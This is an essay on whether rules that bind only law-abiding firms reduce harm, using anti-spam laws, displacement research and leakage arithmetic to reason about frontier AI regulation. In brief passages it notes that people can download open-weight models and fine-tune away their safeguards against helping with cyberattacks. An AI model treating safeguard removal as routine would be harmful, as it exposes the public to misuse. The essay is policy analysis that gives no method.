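# Do Rules That Bind Only Law-Abiding Firms Reduce Harm? Anti-Spam Law and Frontier AI Regulation

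## Who obeys a rule, who ignores it, and who is out of its reach?

Governments have tried to reduce spam by placing duties on whoever sends it, and are now trying to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by placing duties on the companies that build it. Both efforts face the objection that a rule obeyed only by law-abiding firms either changes nothing, because those firms would have behaved well anyway, or makes matters worse, because it restricts them and gives an advantage to people who ignore it. For example, a bank will mostly obey a law on marketing email because it has a known address and money that a court can take, but a criminal who sends fake share tips through hijacked computers will not.

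Australia's record counts against the claim that law-abiding firms would have behaved well without a rule, since some of them break the rule even when there is one. Latitude Finance, a consumer lender, sent more than 2.3 million marketing messages without accurate contact details between March 2024 and April 2025, according to *Latitude Finance pays $3.96m for more spam breaches*, published by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the country's spam law. More than 344,000 of those messages also had no working way to unsubscribe. Latitude had already paid A$1.55 million for similar breaches in 2022. The new penalty of A$3.96 million covered more than 2.7 million breaches, or less than A$1.50 for each. When Telstra, the country's largest telecoms company, broke the consent rules, ACMA (2025) said that "a mature and established company" had no excuse after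 more than 20 years of spam rules.

The claim that such rules make matters worse is harder to test because it depends on what others do once law-abiding firms pull back. Those others differ a good deal in how they respond to a law.

### Three groups

A *covered firm* is bound by a rule and has strong reasons to obey it. Telstra is one example, and OpenAI is another in AI. OpenAI sells access to models that run on servers it controls, and it has offices, investors and contracts that a regulator can threaten. Covered firms still break rules sometimes, as Latitude's two penalties show, but a regulator who finds a breach can act on it.

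A *marginal actor* could obey a rule, stop the activity, or move out of the rule's reach. Alan Ralsky, who said he had once sent more than 70 million messages a day, seemed to be one at the end of 2003. Hansell (2003), in *An Unrepentant Spammer Considers the Risks*, interviewed him for the New York Times around the time President Bush signed the first US federal law on spam. Ralsky had stopped mailing for some weeks. He said the possible fines and prison terms worried him, and he planned to start again with a real return address and an honest unsubscribe list. Another bulk mailer in the article, Brendan Battles, had virtually given up, though he blamed falling response rates, not the law. A third, Scott Richter, vowed to carry on, though New York's attorney general had just sued him and he had lost Omaha Steaks as a client.

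Ralsky did start again, but not as he had planned. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to fraud, money laundering and breaking the law he had said one "would have to be stupid" to violate. In the US Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Four Co-Conspirators Plead Guilty*, prosecutors dated the conspiracy from January 2004, the month the law took effect. The scheme used spam to push up the price of thinly traded shares, which Ralsky's group then sold. A judge sentenced him to 51 months in prison, and the indictment described falsified sender details and relays through other people's computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Three Co-Conspirators Sentenced*. His history shows that a marginal actor's stated intentions are poor evidence, and that some of the people a law unsettles end up doing something worse than before, though one case is not enough to establish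 how many spammers quit.

The AI counterpart of Ralsky in 2003 could be an honest business, such as a small American company that publishes its models for anyone to download and struggles to raise money. If a new law required it to do costly testing, it might do the tests, drop the project, or build its product on a model that a foreign developer has already published.

An *unreachable actor* is someone the rule does not bind, or whom its enforcers cannot find or punish. Peter Levashov of St. Petersburg ran botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely, from the late 1990s until 2017. He used them to send spam and spread malicious software, and he rented them out to others, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Who Operated Kelihos Botnet Pleads Guilty*. American spam law was in force for the last 13 of those years. Spanish police were able to arrest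 him on an American warrant only because he went to Barcelona. The equivalent in AI is a person who downloads a published model, removes the safeguards that stop it from helping with a cyberattack, and runs it at home. No company sees the requests, and no regulator knows there is anyone to look for.

People and businesses can move from one group to another. Levashov came within reach of the law when he went abroad. Peter Severa, one of his aliases and a name from the Russian botnet trade, also appears among the defendants in the indictment of Ralsky, a suburban American mailer. Ralsky complained to Hansell that his hosts in China had decided to follow the new law, which would add $3,000 a month to his costs.

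### What spam is, and what three laws require

Spam usually means "unsolicited bulk e-mail", but *Anti-Spam Legislation* (Schryen, 2007), a survey of laws in 47 countries, calls the term fuzzy because people disagree about what counts as unsolicited and how many messages count as bulk. Lawmakers mostly avoid the word "spam" in their operative rules and regulate "commercial" messages instead, so a shop's newsletter and a fraudster's fake invoice fall under the same duties.

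Anti-spam laws differ most on consent. An *opt-out* rule lets a sender write until the recipient tells it to stop, while an *opt-in* rule requires permission first.

The United States chose an opt-out rule in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, which took effect on 1 January 2004. A commercial email's header must accurately show who sent it and by what route, and its subject line must not mislead. The email must identify itself as an advertisement and give the sender's physical postal address. It must also offer a way to refuse further mail that works for at least 30 days, and the sender has 10 business days to honor a refusal. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the act, warns businesses of a penalty of up to $53,088 for each email that breaks the law.

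The same act displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except those against falsity or deception. A stricter California law was due to take effect on the same day. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes*, a note for business readers, called the California law "alarmingly broad" and said industry supported the federal act so strongly because it displaced that law. But Congress left email providers free to refuse any mail, and that provision is still in the US Code.

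CAN-SPAM applies to criminals as well as honest firms. It carries up to five years in prison for sending bulk mail through a computer the sender has broken into, or for falsifying headers on a large scale. Levashov was legally as bound by it as Telstra would have been, but he was less likely to be found. Congress recognized this problem, writing in the act's findings that spam "cannot be solved by Federal legislation alone" and that technical measures and cooperation with other countries were also needed.

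Australia's *Spam Act 2003* is an opt-in law. It became law in December 2003, and its penalties applied from 10 April 2004. Nobody may send a commercial email, text or instant message without the recipient's consent, and a sender who relies on consent has to produce evidence of it. Messages must accurately identify who authorised them and include a working way to unsubscribe. Some messages from governments, charities, political parties and educational institutions are exempt from the consent rule. Consent may be inferred from an existing relationship, as when a bank tells a saver about a better savings account, but a business may not email someone to ask for consent, since ACMA's *Avoid sending spam* treats the request itself as marketing.

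The Australian act also applies to conduct outside the country, and covers a message if the computer used to open it is in Australia. Its definition of a commercial message includes messages meant to obtain property by deception. Someone in Russia who emails a scam to a person in Sydney therefore breaks Australian law, though that may do little to protect the recipient.

Canada's anti-spam legislation (CASL), which took effect on 1 July 2014, is also opt-in. Penalties run up to C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for a business, and senders who had only implied consent got three years to obtain express consent. Cloudmark, a company that sells spam filtering, supported the law in *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)* but expected little from it. It predicted that spammers who already ignored CAN-SPAM would carry on. Well-prepared businesses would clean up their lists and lose some customers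 who wanted the mail but forgot to say so, while disorganised businesses would break the law by accident.

### Models that a developer can and cannot take back

A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. A frontier model may or may not be *open-weight*. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and have users send requests to the model there, so they can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and train it further, which is often enough to remove its safeguards, the measures that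 stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

Once a developer has released a model for download, it cannot recall it. It can delete its own download page and stop issuing updates, but existing copies work without any connection to the developer, and their owners can pass them on. A licence can forbid harmful use, but some people will obey it, some will ignore it, and some will be out of its reach. A single lawful release by a covered firm can therefore give a finished tool to every actor beyond the law's reach who has the hardware to run it, which was never the case with spam.

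Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. He notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he applies the "makes matters worse" objection to AI. He argues that if the United States banned open-weight models or stopped making them, more dangerous Chinese ones would spread in their place, and American developers would lose the chance to build in protections that are harder to remove. The piece is advocacy, and it gives no measurement of how many users would switch, though a ban's effect depends on that number. A ban would achieve little if nearly everyone who lost an American model took up a Chinese one, but it might achieve a lot if many went without or had to settle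 for something weaker. Economists call the quantity at issue the leakage rate, which is the activity that reappears among actors the rule does not bind, as a share of the activity it removed among covered firms.

### Four ways to count spam

Arguments about whether anti-spam laws worked often go wrong because some people count the messages sent and others count those that reach inboxes. Filters can make these numbers diverge. If a filter begins to catch nine in ten spam messages and spammers respond by sending ten times as many, the same number still reach inboxes. Ralsky described a mild version of this to Hansell when he said that it was taking more mail to get the same response.

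Security companies most often publish spam's share of all email, which depends as much on the volume of legitimate mail as on the volume of spam. Suppose 60 out of 100 emails are spam, about the proportion Schryen reported for 2006. If an opt-in law leads shops to drop ten newsletters whose readers never got round to confirming, spam's share rises from 60% to 67% even though the amount of spam hasn't changed.

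Harm from spam consists of money lost to fraud, infected computers, and time spent deleting unwanted messages. A single convincing message from a fake bank can do more harm than a thousand shoe adverts, so a law that removed mostly adverts could sharply cut the number of messages while barely reducing the harm.

The Government of Canada's *Canada's anti-spam legislation* states that Canadians now receive less spam, but the three figures it gives in support measure neither the spam they receive nor the harm it does. Spam sent from Canada fell 37% within a year, a figure that would be the same if Canadian spammers had moved abroad. Total email reaching Canadian inboxes fell 29%, but that total includes newsletters people liked. The worldwide spam rate fell from 90% in 2015 to 45.1% in 2021, but this is a share of email, not an amount, and the page credits several factors for the fall.

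Complaint counts can also mislead. Cloudmark saw spam reports at one Canadian internet provider rise, if anything, in the weeks before CASL took effect, seemingly in part because businesses preparing to obey the law emailed everyone on their lists to ask permission, and recipients reported the requests as spam.

The number of dangerous requests that a covered AI company's safeguards refuse doesn't show how much harm a rule prevents. Someone who is refused may get an answer elsewhere and do damage with it.

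Judging anti-spam law requires knowing whether total spam fell after CAN-SPAM or only the part that American businesses sent. It also requires knowing whether the senders who left the United States and Canada stopped or carried on from elsewhere, perhaps with a botnet, and what worked against people like Levashov while no court could reach them. For AI, the answer depends largely on whom the current rules bind, how much misuse already happens outside those firms, and whether tighter rules would push more of it there. It also depends on how closely AI resembles spam. Anyone could send spam in 2004 with a cheap computer and a list of addresses, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. A rule that binds the few companies able to train one may therefore also constrain actors outside the law's reach, which no anti-spam law did.

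## How can a rule on one group change the total harm?

If the threat of another fine leads Telstra to stop texting people who never agreed to hear from it, the harm from those texts ends. Total harm may then fall further or rise again, depending on how everyone else responds, including people the rule does not bind.

### How harm can fall

The most direct gain comes from covered firms changing what they do, and its size depends on how they behaved before. If a bank already honored every unsubscribe request, a law requiring it to do so changes nothing. Latitude, however, had more than 344,000 messages to fix. Each such message annoys the recipient for a few seconds, but big firms send a great many of them.

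Marginal actors may also quit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, argues that career criminals are more likely to carry on after a crackdown than opportunists, who won't bother to find new targets or learn new methods. In one of its examples, the authorities closed streets and intensively policed a street prostitution market in London, and researchers found little evidence that the women moved elsewhere. Many had done the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder and riskier. Some bulk mailers in 2003 may have been in a similar position. But most spammers want money, and the guide also warns that offenders with that motive tend to look for something else that pays about as well.

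A rule can help even against people who ignore it, by making honest actors easier to recognise. Suppose an email provider receives 1,000 messages, of which 600 are spam and 400 are wanted. Half of the wanted messages accurately state who sent them, and none of the spam does. If the provider blocks everything without accurate sender details, it stops all the spam but loses 200 wanted messages, which its customers would not accept. If a law then requires accurate details and honest senders mostly obey, so that only 40 wanted messages still lack them, the provider can block all the spam and lose only those 40, even though the spammers haven't changed anything. This works only while criminals can't fake the details. Ralsky's group falsified theirs, so a labelling rule does far more good if the provider has a technical way to check the labels.

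### How harm can rise

A banned activity can move to a country that allows it. Bitcoin mining is a good example. Computers around the world compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's ledger, and the winner collects new coins. The network pays out about the same number of coins however many computers compete. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that when one country's miners shut down, everyone else's expected winnings rise, which attracts new miners until the total amount of mining is roughly back where it started. After China banned mining in 2021, much of it moved to Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheaper and the rules were looser. Kazakhstan then suffered several power cuts.

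The paper, by researchers at blockchain research institutes, concludes that a ban in a country with clean electricity can raise global emissions because the mining moves to places with dirtier power. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that banned mining reappears in other countries in proportion to their existing shares. The paper cites an earlier estimate by Sang and colleagues that a Chinese ban would cut mining's emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing shares, but raise them by 4.4% if miners went wherever mining was most profitable.

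Spammers don't compete for a fixed prize of this kind. Levashov had no reason to send more mail when a mailer in Detroit stopped, unless emptier inboxes made people more likely to read his. But a mailer can move his operation abroad with little effort, and Ralsky was already renting servers in China.

Customers can switch to suppliers that ignore a rule, even if every law-abiding supplier keeps following it. If law-abiding mailing firms begin to refuse purchased address lists, a shop that wants to advertise by bulk email can drop the idea, write only to its own customers, or hire a sender that still accepts such lists, like the owner of a botnet.

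Some striking evidence that customers move comes from a change to a drug, not a new law. In August 2010, a version of the prescription painkiller OxyContin that was harder to abuse came out. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and grew faster in areas where people had had better access to heroin and opioids. It found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and opioids, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new version prevented.

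Some AI users expect something similar. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models, reports that members predicted a black market if trusted sites such as Hugging Face could no longer offer the models, with people downloading them through less secure channels. This is a guess by people who want the models to stay available, but it illustrates how the replacement supply can be worse than the original.

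A law can also push borderline actors into crime. Once CAN-SPAM took effect, a mailer who had been sending truthful adverts to millions had to obey, quit or hide. Hiding could mean prison, and a person who already risks prison has less to lose by committing fraud too. Ralsky's career fits this account, though he might have turned to fraud anyway.

Tighter controls can also draw new people into crime. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from a British centre for research on security threats, reports that port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam improved its security. They bypassed checks or supplied information and access cards.

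### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple sum combines most of these effects:

net harm avoided = hR × (activity removed among covered firms) − hU × (activity that reappears elsewhere)

For spam, the unit of activity is one message. hR is the harm done by each message a covered firm sends, and hU is the harm done by each message that shifts to senders the rule does not bind. Marginal actors who quit count only in the first term. Those who turn to crime count in both, because they stop one activity and take up another.

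If A is the activity removed and L is the leakage rate, the activity that reappears is L × A, and the sum becomes A × (hR − L × hU). This is zero at the break-even leakage rate, L = hR/hU. The rule reduces harm if leakage is below that rate and increases harm if leakage is above it.

In an invented example, a law leads covered senders to stop 10 million messages a day, each of which did one unit of harm. Criminals send 3 million extra messages as a result, and each of these does five units of harm. The law removes 10 million units and adds 15 million, so total harm rises even though the number of messages falls by 7 million. The leakage rate, which is the number of extra messages divided by the number stopped, is 30%, above the break-even rate of 20%. With 2 million extra messages, total harm would stay the same. With 1 million, it would fall by 5 million units, half the harm that the stopped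 messages had done.

hU has to describe the messages that actually reappear, which may be different from the average criminal email. A shoe advert that moves from a mailing firm to a botnet is still a shoe advert, although it now also harms the owners of the hijacked computers. A mailer who swaps shoe adverts for fake share tips raises the harm per message by much more. If the activity moves to people who do it less harmfully, hU is smaller than hR and the break-even rate is above 100%, so the rule helps even if all of the activity moves.

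Leakage also includes only increases that the rule caused. Suppose criminals in the example would have sent those 3 million extra messages anyway, because botnets were getting cheaper. In that case the law prevented 10 million units of harm, but a critic who compared the totals before and after it would wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

The gain has a ceiling. If covered firms cause 7% of the harm, perfect obedience alone cannot remove more than 7%. Partial obedience and leakage reduce this further:

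share of total harm avoided = s × c × (1 − L/L*)

Here s is the covered firms' share of the harm, c is the fraction of their harm that the rule removes, and L* is the break-even leakage rate, at which total harm doesn't change. If covered firms cause 7% of the harm, the rule removes half of that, and leakage is 10% against a break-even rate of 20%, total harm falls by 1.75%. The rule could raise total harm by much more than it could lower it. If it removes all of the covered activity but criminals take over all of that activity and do five times as much harm with it, total harm rises by 28%.

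A rule can also make honest senders easier to recognise, which reduces harm from people who neither stop nor move. Neither formula includes this effect. When covered firms cause only 7% of the harm, it could reduce harm more than their compliance does. If clearer labelling let filters prevent a tenth of the harm that everyone else causes, total harm would fall by 9.3%.

### Measured leakage

Economists have studied the problem most closely in pollution control, where a government can often regulate domestic factories but not their foreign competitors. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on how firms compete over time, explains that compliance costs put regulated firms at a disadvantage, so supply shifts to unregulated firms and total pollution may rise. One study it describes compared ways of distributing pollution permits in the American cement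 industry, which faces imports from unregulated countries. In some cases, the harm from lost cement output and increased emissions abroad outweighed the benefit of the carbon cuts, and the losses were largest where firms bore the full cost of compliance.

*Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative leakage rate of 25–30% or much higher for steel under the European Union's carbon market, unless environmental efficiency improves. How much harm a leakage rate implies depends on what is counted. Economists usually count carbon leakage in tonnes of emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a factory emits it, so the break-even rate is 100%. Leakage of 25–30% would therefore leave 70–75% of the European cut intact. Counted in tonnes of steel, the break-even rate would be lower if foreign mills were dirtier, and 50% if they emitted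 twice as much per tonne of steel.

Laws on pornography websites provide more recent evidence, and are closer to spam because users can switch sites in seconds. Since 2023, 25 American states have required websites to verify users' ages, and Pornhub and some other prominent sites responded by blocking all users in those states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* tracked individuals' browsing and found that total time on adult sites fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and 10 moved from complying sites to other sites.

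By those figures, the complying sites lost 20 hours, of which 10 reappeared elsewhere, a leakage rate of 50%. The restrictions would therefore have increased total harm if an hour on a noncompliant site did more than twice as much harm as an hour on a compliant one. Counting the VPN hours as leakage would raise the rate to 80%. The study measured hours of viewing, but the laws aim to protect children, for whom the change could be much larger or smaller than the 10% drop in overall viewing.

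*Age verification and public adaptation* used searches instead. Three months after one state passed its law, searches for a large complying site had fallen by about 51%, searches for a large noncomplying site had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs had risen by 23.6%. These percentages don't show that nearly all the lost visits moved, because the two sites may have started with different numbers of searches. If the complying site had started with 100 searches and the other with 40, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained only 19.

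### Displacement of crime

Criminologists have asked the same question about police patrols, locks and cameras, and have mostly found less displacement than sceptics expected. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Crime moved in a minority of cases, and when it did, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction. In about as many cases the benefits spread, meaning that crime also fell among places or targets the measure had not covered. Criminologists call this diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the review's results by the way in which crime could move:

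| Crime could move to | Times researchers checked | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion are about even in the bottom row largely because of the first row, which covers movement to another place. In the other rows, researchers found displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in only 52 (17%). The record is less reassuring for changes of method and type of crime, and for spam, a switch to hijacked computers or from adverts to fraud matters at least as much as a change of address.

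Later reviews of policing that targets places mostly agree. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, combined studies of police forces that concentrated on a few high-crime streets or addresses. Of 40 tests that looked for effects in surrounding areas, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement. *A location discrete choice model of crime* reports that even those patrols prevented 53 violent crimes after subtracting the displaced ones.

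The main exception is an experiment in Bogotá that covered 1,919 street segments. Property crime increased nearby by more than the extra policing reduced it on the targeted streets, so leakage was above 100%. Braga and colleagues criticise how the experiment classified crimes and say its treated and untreated streets were so close together that the policing probably affected both.

Most of these tests covered only areas right next to the targeted ones. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* pooled 20 studies of larger areas and found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. That is better evidence about a national law, although even a large police district is a small part of a country.

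CREST found displacement in 38 of the 69 studies published up to March 2021 that looked for it, or 55%. A difference in counting helps explain why this seems to contradict the older work. CREST counted a study if it found any form of displacement, so a study that looked for five kinds had five chances to count, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it. It advises comparing the harm an intervention prevents with the harm it causes, and says that studies seldom report this. Criminologists have often measured how much crime moved, but seldom the formula's hR and hU.

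Displacement may also be greater online than on the street. Street offenders tend to stay close to places they know, need time to learn new methods, and may find that rivals already control the next corner. A spammer can rent a server on another continent as easily as one nearby, and a mailer who had never hijacked a computer could rent a botnet. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that its own figures may undercount displacement, because offenders can move to places that supply no data or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

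## Did the US anti-spam law reduce the total amount of spam?

Spam kept growing for years after CAN-SPAM took effect in January 2004. It is hard to tell whether the law slowed that growth, because spam was already growing fast before 2004 and might have grown even faster without the law.

An opt-out law also does little to limit the volume of spam. A mailer could obey all of CAN-SPAM and send as many messages as before. The total would fall if recipients opted out and senders stopped emailing them, if marginal actors like Ralsky quit, or if prosecutors put big spammers out of business. It could rise if cautious businesses decided the law had made bulk email respectable.

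### A test that rests on one month

In *CAN SPAM Act*, the criminologist Kigerl (2009) counted the spam messages that reached a set of bait addresses in each of the 131 months from February 1998 to December 2008, a total of 2,071,965. Bait addresses are email accounts created only so that spammers will find them and add them to their lists. He then tested statistically whether the monthly count changed in January 2004.

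Spam tends to grow by a percentage and not by a fixed number of messages, and each month's count starts from roughly where the last one ended. Kigerl therefore took the logarithm of each monthly count and analysed how much that figure changed from one month to the next. In effect he fitted this equation:

change in log(spam) = 0.069 − 0.132 × J + noise

J is 1 for January 2004 and 0 otherwise. The 0.069 means spam grew by about 7% in an ordinary month. The −0.132 means the count for January 2004 was about 12% below what ordinary growth would have produced. That estimate had a standard error of 0.335 and a p-value of .694, so if the law had no effect, random variation would produce a gap at least this big about 69% of the time. Kigerl concluded that the act had "no observable impact on the amount of spam sent".

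His test had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate fall in spam only if the fall was about 60% or more. The 95% confidence interval around his estimate runs from −0.789 to 0.525, so the result is consistent with an immediate effect of CAN-SPAM anywhere from a 55% fall in spam to a 69% rise.

The interval is this wide because the estimate depends on a single month. Kigerl's model treats the law's effect as a one-time shift in the level of spam. In a series of monthly changes, that shift appears only in the change from December 2003 to January 2004. The other 129 changes show how fast spam usually grew and how much it fluctuated, by roughly a third in a typical month. The standard errors he reports are consistent with this. If the estimate had drawn on all 60 months after the law, its standard error would have been nearer 0.06 than 0.335.

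Kigerl's model would also have missed a gradual effect. If spammers had ignored the law until the first convictions and then quit a few at a time over two years, the model would have treated the decline as ordinary variation, because there would have been no unusual change in January 2004. Kigerl did not test whether spam grew more slowly in the five years after the law than in the six years before it.

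Some of the variation came from the archive itself. In 2006 its owner switched on a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any misspelt username at a domain, and the count shot up between August and October, mostly with duplicates. Taking logarithms shrinks such a spike but doesn't remove it. Kigerl also noted that his series begins when spam was new and rare. Growth from such a small base was probably inevitable, and he suspected that this made the years before 2004 a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards without the law.

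He also had no comparison country. A fall in spam in January 2004 might have come from a better filter or a quiet month, and data from a country without a new law would have helped separate these causes from the law's effect. But a good comparison would have been hard to find, since American mailers also emailed people abroad and Australia's penalties took effect that April.

Kigerl compared his monthly counts with a summary of 479,701,868 messages that the FTC had collected between 2000 and 2007, and the two series had a rank correlation of 0.81. This is some evidence that his bait addresses were not unusual. But any two series that climb steeply for years will correlate strongly, even if they differ in a particular month, and his result depends on a particular month.

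Bait addresses are also a limited test of an opt-out law, because nobody reads the mail sent to them and so presumably nobody unsubscribes. If a million people had told shops to stop writing in 2004 and the shops had obeyed, Kigerl's count would not have changed. His data mostly come from senders who gather addresses from the web without asking, so the data are better evidence about marginal and unreachable actors than about covered firms.

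### The official verdict

Four years earlier, the Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report required by Congress, had been much more positive. It called the act effective because many legitimate marketers had adopted the practices the law demanded, and because agencies and email providers had gained another way to sue spammers. They had brought more than 50 cases in just under two years. Neither reason concerns the amount of spam, which the report discussed separately.

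The report said that spam volume had begun to decline. Its main figure came from MX Logic, an email filtering company, which classed 67% of the email it processed in the first eight months of 2005 as spam, down 9% from a year earlier. The report also said that members of AOL, then a very large email provider, had received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

The agency attributed the drop in spam reaching inboxes to better filtering, not to the act. Its staff had tested the filters by posting email addresses on the internet and tracking what arrived. One free webmail provider blocked 86% of the spam sent to those addresses, and another blocked 95%.

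At the end of the law's first year, when 77% of the email MX Logic handled was spam, its technology chief Scott Chasin said the act had had "no meaningful impact", according to iTnews' *Spam proliferates despite year-old CAN-SPAM Act*. In September 2005 the company was more optimistic, suggesting that better defences and high-profile prosecutions might be having some effect. But Chief Marketer's *Spam Drops in 2005* reported that the company's monthly figure rose from a low of 60% in May to 78% in November. Spam's share was therefore back above the 2004 average the month before the government's report came out.

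Spam's share of email kept fluctuating. MX Logic measured it at 70% in April 2005, 56% in March 2006 and 61% in April 2006, according to Dark Reading's *MX Reports Email Security* (2006). Late in 2006, Chasin said spam traffic had doubled, and in some cases quadrupled, since a jump in October. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* took its title from his view of the law. When the Federal Trade Commission announced a summit on spam for July 2007, it acknowledged that filtering companies were reporting rising volumes, mainly from botnets. The decline it had reported in 2005 lasted about a year at most.

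### What AOL counted

The 75% fall at AOL measured complaints. AOL had counted how often members pressed a "Report Spam" button, along with several other things, and Government Technology's *Major ISP Sees Decline in Spam Sent to Members* set out the figures:

| Daily average at AOL | Late 2003 | Late 2004 | Fall, as AOL gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to members from the internet | 2.1 billion | 1.6 billion | 22% |
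| Spam blocked on arrival | 2.4 billion (the year's peak) | 1.2 billion | 50% |
| Spam diverted to members' spam folders | 100 million | 40 million | 60% |
| Spam reports from members | almost 11 million | 2.2 million | over 75% |

The falls get larger further down the table, where the figures depend more on AOL's filters and its members' tolerance for spam. The first row best reflects what spammers were doing. It shows a 22% fall in all incoming mail, which AOL believed was almost entirely spam. The second row exaggerates the drop because it compares a peak with an average.

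AOL gave most of the credit to its own technical measures, and some to lawsuits and prosecutions under tougher federal and state laws. CAN-SPAM let email providers sue, so the act may have helped. But a spammer who fears AOL's lawyers can delete the AOL addresses from a list and keep mailing everyone else. CRN's *AOL Reports Drop In Spam Messages* says AOL spokesman Nicholas Graham attributed the drop largely to spammers moving on, and InternetNews' *AOL Winning Its Spam Battle?* quotes him saying they would "have to go somewhere else". If he was right, some of the spam that AOL's customers stopped receiving went to other providers' customers instead.

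Even AOL's gain was short-lived. It blocked an average of 1.5 billion spam messages a day in 2005, according to InternetNews' *AOL*, and 556 billion over the year, slightly more than in 2004.

### How spam could rise and fall in the same year

Data from another filtering company, MessageLabs, have been cited as evidence both for and against a decline in spam. Kigerl's review of earlier work cites its estimate that spam rose from 60% of all email in the year before CAN-SPAM to 80% by the end of the law's first year, while the FTC's report cited MessageLabs in support of a decline. Both uses were accurate, because spam's share rose steeply and then fell. Spam was 63% of the email MessageLabs scanned in late December 2003, increased until July 2004, and was down to 65% in July 2005. *More Evidence Spam Has Peaked* (Seltzer, 2005) puts the July 2004 peak at 94.5%. The trend therefore depends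 on the dates chosen, but over the law's first year and a half, spam's share barely changed.

Changes in spam's share of email also understate changes in its volume. If p is spam's share, there are p/(1 − p) spam messages for every legitimate one, which is 1.5 at 60%, 4 at 80% and about 17 at 94.5%. If the volume of legitimate mail held steady, spam grew 2.7-fold when its share rose from 60% to 80%, and shrank by about three quarters when its share fell from 94.5% to 80%. It is hard to believe that a law caused either change, let alone both within a year. Spam campaigns start and stop, and a large one can outweigh whatever effect a law has.

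Other companies reported steadier levels of spam. Seltzer, who wrote about computer security for eWeek, reported that Symantec's Brightmail service had found spam steady at 66% or 67% of email for five months, while Postini, another filtering company, put it between 75% and 80% throughout 2004. These companies scanned mail for different customers and had no common definition of spam, so the FTC refused to compare figures from different sources. When Seltzer asked around about AOL's numbers, people usually replied that nobody else was seeing anything similar but that it was possible.

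He also noted that AOL wanted to look better than its rivals at deterring spammers, while companies that sell filters benefit when spam looks like a serious threat. Still, he was inclined to believe all of them. They may well have been measuring different parts of the same traffic. AOL could receive 500 million fewer messages a day while other networks received more. At the same time, good filters could keep spam out of inboxes, and spam's share of email could rise or fall from month to month.

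People noticed a less dramatic change in their own inboxes. In an early 2005 survey by the Pew Internet Project, 47% of people with personal email accounts said the amount of spam they received had not changed, while 28% said they were getting more and 22% said they were getting less. These answers don't suggest that spam was declining, even though the law had been in force for a year and filters had been improving throughout.

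### Trials, fines and jail

Kigerl's later paper *Deterring Spammers*, which he summarises in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), had a better design and more data: 5,490,905 spam messages from March 1998 to November 2013. A plot of the monthly counts again showed no obvious break in January 2004, nor in May 2008, when new rules tightened the duties on senders.

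This time, instead of treating the law as a single change, he used news articles to code thirteen measures of how actively the authorities enforced it each month, then compared them with the amount of spam that arrived the following month. More ongoing trials, more convictions and more total days that spammers spent in detention were each associated with less spam. Fines made no detectable difference, and more news articles mentioning spammers being detained were associated with more spam.

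Kigerl interprets this as deterrence. He argues that many spammers earn enough to treat a fine as a business cost, but fear long prison sentences. Short detentions have the opposite effect, he says, because other spammers read about them and conclude that the punishment is trivial. He recommends longer sentences, more prosecutions and a wider right to sue.

The design has advantages over his earlier one. Because enforcement varied from month to month, the result no longer depends on January 2004 alone. Trials also came before the spam counts they were supposed to influence, and courts set trial dates for reasons that have little to do with the previous month's spam. *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2014), the dissertation that used the same messages, also controlled for economic and technological trends.

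Still, he tried many measures, and some could look significant by chance. With thirteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one such result is about 49%, while the chance of four is around 0.3%. But his measures are far from independent, since trials lead to convictions and convictions lead to detention, so the four findings may amount to one or two. The dissertation compared 17 measures of spammers' behaviour with 11 measures of enforcement and public attention, giving 187 possible pairings. About nine of those would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

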